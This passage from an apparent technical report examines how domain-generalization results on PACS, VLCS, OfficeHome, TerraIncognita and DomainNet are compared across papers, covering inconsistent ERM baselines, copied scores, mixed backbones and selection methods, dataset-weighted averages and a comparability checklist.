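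Accuracy on VLCS can rise by a few points at most. A larger CLIP model doesn't help (82.4% zero-shot with ViT-L/14, versus 82.8% with ViT-B/16 in the same experiments), which is consistent with the idea that single labels for crowded scenes limit the score. A larger model still helps on OfficeHome, where Chen and colleagues reached 89.2% with ViT-L/14. The reference model's 86.2% is clearly not an upper limit, since fine-tuning probably damaged that model too.

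Of the four datasets, only TerraIncognita still depends heavily on training on the source domains. In Gan and Wei's results, ERM gains 27.5 points over the zero-shot score on TerraIncognita and at most 1.3 on the other three. The best method on TerraIncognita is 29 points behind the reference model. Near-identical burst frames may widen that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

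## Comparing results from different papers

Published scores for plain ERM on PACS range from 62.2% to 85.7%. The highest is from the first version of the DomainBed paper. The lowest is from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), which used ERM as a baseline. All four papers below hold out one domain at a time and start from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

| ERM on PACS | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
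|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, first version (July 2020) | 88.1% | 77.9% | 97.8% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, final version (2021) | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues (June 2026) | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| Behnam and Wang (October 2026) | 66.0% | 51.8% | 93.2% | 37.6% | 62.2% |

### Why one baseline has four scores

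Average accuracy hardly changed between the two DomainBed versions, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points on paintings and rose by 2.9 on cartoons. Both versions describe the same ERM procedure, so the text doesn't explain these changes.

ERM's fall on paintings is probably mostly chance. If a change in the code had made paintings harder, most methods should have lost about as much as ERM. But the average accuracy on paintings of the nine methods that appear in both versions fell by only 0.8 points, from 86.4% to 85.6%, and the individual changes varied widely. MLDG, a meta-learning method, lost 3.6 points, while MMD, which matches feature distributions across domains, gained 1.6. ERM's standard errors of 0.1 and 0.4 make chance look unlikely, but each comes from only three repetitions. Pooling the errors of all methods in each version gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference.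 ERM's fall is 2.6 times that, which is less unusual for the largest of four changes than it would be for a single change.

On TerraIncognita, for example, MMD had the highest score of nine methods in the first version (49.3%) and the lowest of fourteen in the final version (42.2%).

Nguyen and colleagues report an ERM score on PACS that is 1.7 points below DomainBed's final figure, mainly because of lower accuracy on cartoons and sketches. Their PACS numbers match neither version of DomainBed, so they come from other training runs. The exact cause of the gap is uncertain, but random variation between runs could explain it. The standard deviation between repetitions is about 1.1 points, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.9. Three other groups reran ERM with a ResNet-50 and got 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.4%. DomainBed's 85.5% is therefore at the upper end of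 what this baseline usually scores, and a new method that reaches 85.5% may be a point or so better than a typical ERM run.

Behnam and Wang ran a different experiment, in which they froze a ResNet-18 and trained only a small network on top of its features. DomainBed's ERM scores 79.1% with a ResNet-18 when all layers are trained, so about 6 points of the 23-point gap come from the smaller backbone and about 17 from freezing it. Taking the two changes in the opposite order gives a similar split. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a frozen ResNet-50 with only a new final layer trained averages 67.3%, 18 points below DomainBed's ERM with the same backbone.

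Behnam and Wang's ERM is 4 points worse than DomainBed's final version on photos and 42 points worse on sketches, as one would expect, since sketches look least like ImageNet. Freezing lowers accuracy far less on the other datasets they tested. Their ERM is 1.5 points below DomainBed's ResNet-18 on VLCS and 3.5 below on OfficeHome.

Behnam and Wang froze the backbone so that every method used the same features and any difference in accuracy had to come from the training objective. Their own method, SaCRL, is meant to identify which kind of causal structure links image and label. It beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS in this setup, which is a valid comparison within one table, apart from a selection problem described below. But SaCRL scored only 64.3%, about 21 points below DomainBed's ERM, so the result doesn't support their claim of state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS. When they also trained all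 layers, with photos as the target, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

### Fourteen methods under one protocol

The best way to remove such differences is to rerun every method with the same code. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed the PACS scores that earlier papers had published and then trained many of the same methods themselves. Four of them illustrate how much the setup had contributed:

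| Method | Published PACS score | Score in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| MLDG | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| VREx (penalizes differences in loss between source domains) | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| SagNet | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| RSC | 87.8% | 85.2% |

The published scores span almost 18 points, while the reruns span 1.4. The two published scores near 70% are close to what Li and colleagues got with AlexNet in 2017, so an older backbone probably explains them. RSC scored well above ERM in the published results but slightly below it in the reruns.

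ERM averaged 66.6% over all seven datasets under training-domain validation. CORAL averaged 67.5%, SagNet 67.2%, and Mixup and MLDG 66.7%, while the other nine methods scored below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three selection methods. This is true for training-domain validation and the oracle, but not for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2% in their own table. Most of that 1.8-point lead comes from TerraIncognita, Colored MNIST and OfficeHome.

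It also applies only to averages. On Colored MNIST, for example, ARM beat ERM by 4.7 points.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also claimed that carefully implemented ERM outperforms the best published results. In the first version, ERM beat the best earlier score on all four datasets compared (Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome). The final version added newer papers to the comparison, and three of these had higher PACS scores than ERM. ERM still had the highest average, but by only 0.3 percentage points (81.9% to 81.6%).

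Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that nobody can prove a broad claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because it doesn't specify the experimental setting. They limit their own claim to their setting and leave readers to judge whether that setting is relevant.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain the near-ties between ERM and other methods partly by the fact that most methods can imitate ERM, for example by setting a penalty weight to zero. DomainBed's search doesn't quite allow this. The MMD weight is never below 0.1, and the IRM and VREx weights range from 0.1 to 100,000, with half of the draws above 100. This may be one reason these three methods score 7 to 17.5 points below ERM on DomainNet. A search that included zero could have matched ERM there.

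"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" advises practitioners to use ERM, "a safe contender", or CORAL, which had the highest average score. That still seems reasonable for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but CORAL's advantage is less dependable with other backbones.

### Later methods against ERM

Several later papers report larger gains than any in DomainBed. With a ResNet-50, SWAD averages 66.9% over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, 3.6 points above DomainBed's ERM and 2.7 above the ERM that Cha and colleagues trained themselves. Some of the same researchers introduced MIRO in 2022 and reported an average of 65.9%, 1.7 points above their own ERM. *ERM++* reports an improvement of more than 5% over earlier ERM baselines, mainly from training ERM more carefully.

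SWAD has the best independent support. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* reran it with backbones pretrained without labels, and SWAD beat ERM by 3.3 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.0 with a transformer. A simpler form of weight averaging by Arpit and colleagues also gained 1.1 to 4.0 points over their own ERM baseline on the four datasets, close to SWAD's gains of 1.8 to 3.9.

Teterwak and colleagues' rerun of MIRO doesn't confirm MIRO's ResNet-50 result, because they used an image-text backbone and a weak ERM baseline. The *ERM++* figure comes from the *ERM++* paper itself. It also affects how to read the other results, because if better training alone can add five points to ERM, careful training might also match a method that beats standard ERM by two points.

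### Copied baselines

Rerunning ten baselines on five datasets takes a lot of compute, so many researchers copy scores from earlier papers. Nguyen and colleagues list ERM's accuracy on the four TerraIncognita locations as 50.8±1.8, 42.5±0.7, 57.9±0.6 and 37.6±1.2. All eight numbers match those in the first version of DomainBed, so they copied them from there, either directly or through another paper. The scores were six years old by then, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had replaced them with lower ones in 2021.

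Copying a baseline score doesn't always favour the new method, and here the copied score is 1.1 points higher than the 2021 one. But the difference between the two rows then includes everything that changed between the two experiments. On DomainNet, for example, SWAD is 5.6 points above DomainBed's ERM but only 2.5 above the ERM that Cha and colleagues trained themselves, probably for longer. More than half of the 5.6-point gain therefore comes from something other than SWAD.

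Weak reruns can mislead as well. Nguyen and colleagues argue that forcing features to match across all source domains discards useful information, and the methods that do this score badly in their tables. The same methods did better in DomainBed, with the same type of backbone and the same selection rule:

| Average over PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet | Nguyen and colleagues | DomainBed |
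|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| IRM | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| DANN | 52.2% | 58.6% |

The ERM averages agree, but the other three methods score 3 to 6 points lower than in DomainBed, and CORAL drops from above ERM to below it. A smaller hyperparameter search could cause these drops, since these methods have more settings to tune than ERM. A reader who saw only the 2026 scores would think these methods do much more harm than DomainBed found.

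### Mixed backbones and mixed selection

The main results table in the same paper lists methods with three different backbones, and the best method is a transformer with extra components. Nguyen and colleagues call it MESSI. It sends each image through a weighted mixture of six small networks, known as experts, and makes features match only between the domains that an expert handles. MESSI scores 90.9% on PACS, 7.1 points above the ERM row at the top of the table. The other PACS results in the paper make it possible to divide up that lead:

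| Model | PACS | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 83.8% | |
| ERM, DeiT-S/16 | 86.2% | 2.4 |
| Mixture of experts on DeiT-S/16, without feature matching | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| MESSI on DeiT-S/16 | 90.9% | 1.8 |

The paper's main idea accounts for about a quarter of the lead. Nguyen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the rows that show this, since many papers include only the first and last rows.

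A change of backbone can also make a gain look smaller. On TerraIncognita, ERM is 5.2 points worse with the DeiT transformer than with the ResNet-50, so MESSI leads the ResNet-50 ERM by 2.1 points and the DeiT one by 7.3. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested in 2021 that a backbone's ImageNet accuracy mostly determines how well it does on these benchmarks. That may hold for PACS and OfficeHome, but it fits TerraIncognita poorly.

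Mixed selection methods are harder to spot because they rarely have their own column. Behnam and Wang chose the weight of SaCRL's invariance penalty from four values by accuracy on the target domain, which they disclose and call oracle selection. ERM has no penalty, so SaCRL gets up to four attempts at the target domain while ERM gets one. This could explain part of SaCRL's 2.1-point lead on PACS.

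### Averages over different datasets

The same ERM results from the 2021 DomainBed paper give very different averages depending on which datasets are included:

| Datasets in the average | ERM |
|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome | 81.9% |
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome | 76.5% |
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita | 68.9% |
| all seven DomainBed datasets | 66.6% |
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita, DomainNet | 63.3% |
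| PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita, DomainNet | 59.8% |

The choice of which datasets to average over also changes the gaps between methods. ARM is 0.5 points behind ERM over all seven datasets but 1.6 points behind over the five that aren't variants of MNIST, because its one large success is on Colored MNIST.

SWAD's average of 66.9% is higher than MESSI's 66.2%, but SWAD's average covers five datasets and MESSI's leaves out VLCS. Over the same four datasets as MESSI, SWAD averages 63.8%, less than MESSI. The two methods also use different backbones, so even this comparison is not like for like.

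### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks published scores on a benchmark, usually by accuracy alone. Sorting some of the PACS scores in this way gives the following order:

| Entry | PACS | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SHED (Gan and Wei) | 97.6% | CLIP backbone, pretrained on captioned web images |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 97.0% | no training on PACS at all |
| MESSI (Nguyen and colleagues) | 90.9% | DeiT transformer with a mixture of experts |
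| Six averaged networks (Arpit and colleagues) | 88.6% | six networks at test time |
| SWAD (Cha and colleagues) | 88.1% | ResNet-50 with averaged weights |
| ERM with oracle selection (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | 88.0% | best of 100 settings on labelled target images |
| ERM (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | 85.5% | ResNet-50 with source images only |
| SaCRL (Behnam and Wang) | 64.3% | frozen ResNet-18, penalty weight chosen on the target |

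The first column of scores is very weak evidence about which training method is better. The model in second place never trained on the benchmark, and plain ERM nearly matches SWAD because its experimenters could look at the target labels. SaCRL is last, although it beat every baseline in its own paper. A useful leaderboard would need a separate list for each combination of backbone, pretraining and selection method, and most of those lists would be short.

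Nguyen and colleagues also tested MESSI on the camera-trap task in WILDS, but they warned readers not to compare the scores with the WILDS leaderboard because they had used smaller images and simpler preprocessing. Their comparison with two similar methods is still informative because they trained all three the same way.

### Which datasets decide the average

Averages over datasets give each one equal weight, but that doesn't mean each has equal influence on the ranking. If all methods score within two points of each other on VLCS and are 18 points apart on DomainNet, DomainNet mostly decides who wins. Write x_d for the methods' scores on dataset d and A for their averages over D datasets. The share of the variation in A that comes from dataset d is

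$$\text{share}_d=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_d,\,A)}{D\,\text{Var}(A)}$$

and the shares add up to one. For DomainBed's fourteen methods under training-domain validation, they are:

| Dataset | Lowest and highest score | Range | Share of the variation in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.7% to 78.8% | 2.1 | 2% |
| PACS | 82.6% to 86.3% | 3.7 | 6% |
| OfficeHome | 64.3% to 68.7% | 4.4 | 10% |
| TerraIncognita | 42.2% to 48.6% | 6.4 | 20% |
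| DomainNet | 23.4% to 41.5% | 18.1 | 61% |

TerraIncognita and DomainNet together account for about 82% of the variation. Much of that is due to MMD, which scored 23.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 9.5. This is consistent with one of three runs collapsing. Without MMD, the two datasets still account for about two thirds of the variation.

Whether VREx beats ERM on average depends on whether DomainNet is included. Over the four datasets in this report, VREx averages 69.0% and ERM 68.9%. With DomainNet added, VREx is 1.4 percentage points behind ERM.

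Part of TerraIncognita's influence on the ranking is also noise, given how much its scores vary between repetitions.

Average ranks avoid the problem of unequal ranges. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks on the five datasets, where ranks run from 1 (best) to 14 and tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Place | Average rank | Place |
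|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 64.6% | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| SagNet | 64.2% | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| MLDG | 63.6% | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Mixup | 63.4% | 4 | 5.9 | 5 |
| ERM | 63.3% | 5 | 5.6 | 4 |
| MTL (adds a summary of each domain to the classifier's input) | 62.9% | 6 | 8.4 | 8 |
| VREx | 61.9% | 10 | 7.4 | 6 |
| GroupDRO | 60.7% | 13 | 12.0 | 14 |
| MMD | 58.8% | 14 | 10.6 | 13 |

CORAL and SagNet lead on both average accuracy and average rank, which makes their lead more credible. The middle of the list changes more, and VREx moves up four places. MMD remains near the bottom, but its average rank of 10.6 is much less extreme than its average accuracy.

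Ranks have the opposite weakness, because they exaggerate tiny differences. On VLCS, the methods in seventh and thirteenth place differ by only 0.4 points, which is well within the noise, yet this counts as much as a six-place gap on DomainNet. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table, so average ranks from different papers can't be compared. An average rank is a useful check on an average accuracy, and if the two disagree, it is better to look at the scores on the individual datasets.

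### A checklist, applied to one table

The checks below cover the differences that most often make two results incomparable. The right-hand column applies them to the main results table in Nguyen and colleagues, which has twelve rows and covers PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. GMoE, the strongest rival method in the table, is an earlier mixture-of-experts model with the same DeiT-S/16 backbone.

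| Check | Result for the MESSI table |
|---|---|
| Do both numbers use the same version of the dataset? | Yes. All rows use the DomainBed versions. |
| Do they use the same source and target domains? | Yes. One domain is the target and all the others are sources. |
| Do they share a backbone, its pretraining and the set of trained layers? | Not across the whole table. Five rows use a ResNet-50, six use DeiT-S/16 and one uses the smaller DeiT-Ti/16. |
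| Do they share a selection method? | Yes, according to the caption: training-domain validation. |
| Did the same people run both, with the same code? | Not for ERM with a ResNet-50, whose TerraIncognita scores date from 2020. |
| Did both get similar tuning and compute? | No. MESSI takes about 6 times as long to train as GMoE and 12 times as long as ERM with a ResNet-50. |
| How many runs are there, and what does ± mean? | Three seeds. The caption doesn't define ±. |
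| Is the difference larger than the noise? | Against GMoE, yes on PACS (3.6 points) and OfficeHome (2.6). On TerraIncognita (1.1) it depends on what ± means, and on DomainNet (0.8) the answer is no. |
| Which target domains produce the gain? | On PACS, mostly sketches (7.4 points over GMoE) and cartoons (5.0). Photos contribute 0.2. |
| Do both averages cover the same datasets? | Only within the table. VLCS is missing, so the average doesn't match the usual five-dataset one. |

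The most impressive comparison in the table, MESSI's 66.2% against 59.8% for the ResNet-50 ERM, fails the checks. The six DeiT-S/16 rows are comparable with each other, and among them MESSI leads GMoE by 2.0 points on average. That lead comes mainly from PACS and OfficeHome. MESSI also takes longer to train, and in the same time GMoE could have been tuned over several times as many hyperparameter settings.

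On TerraIncognita, LFME with a ResNet-50 has the best score, 49.5%, against 49.3% for MESSI. The backbones differ, so the two scores don't show which training method is better. But for someone who only needs a classifier for new camera locations, they give no reason to choose MESSI, which needs more compute.
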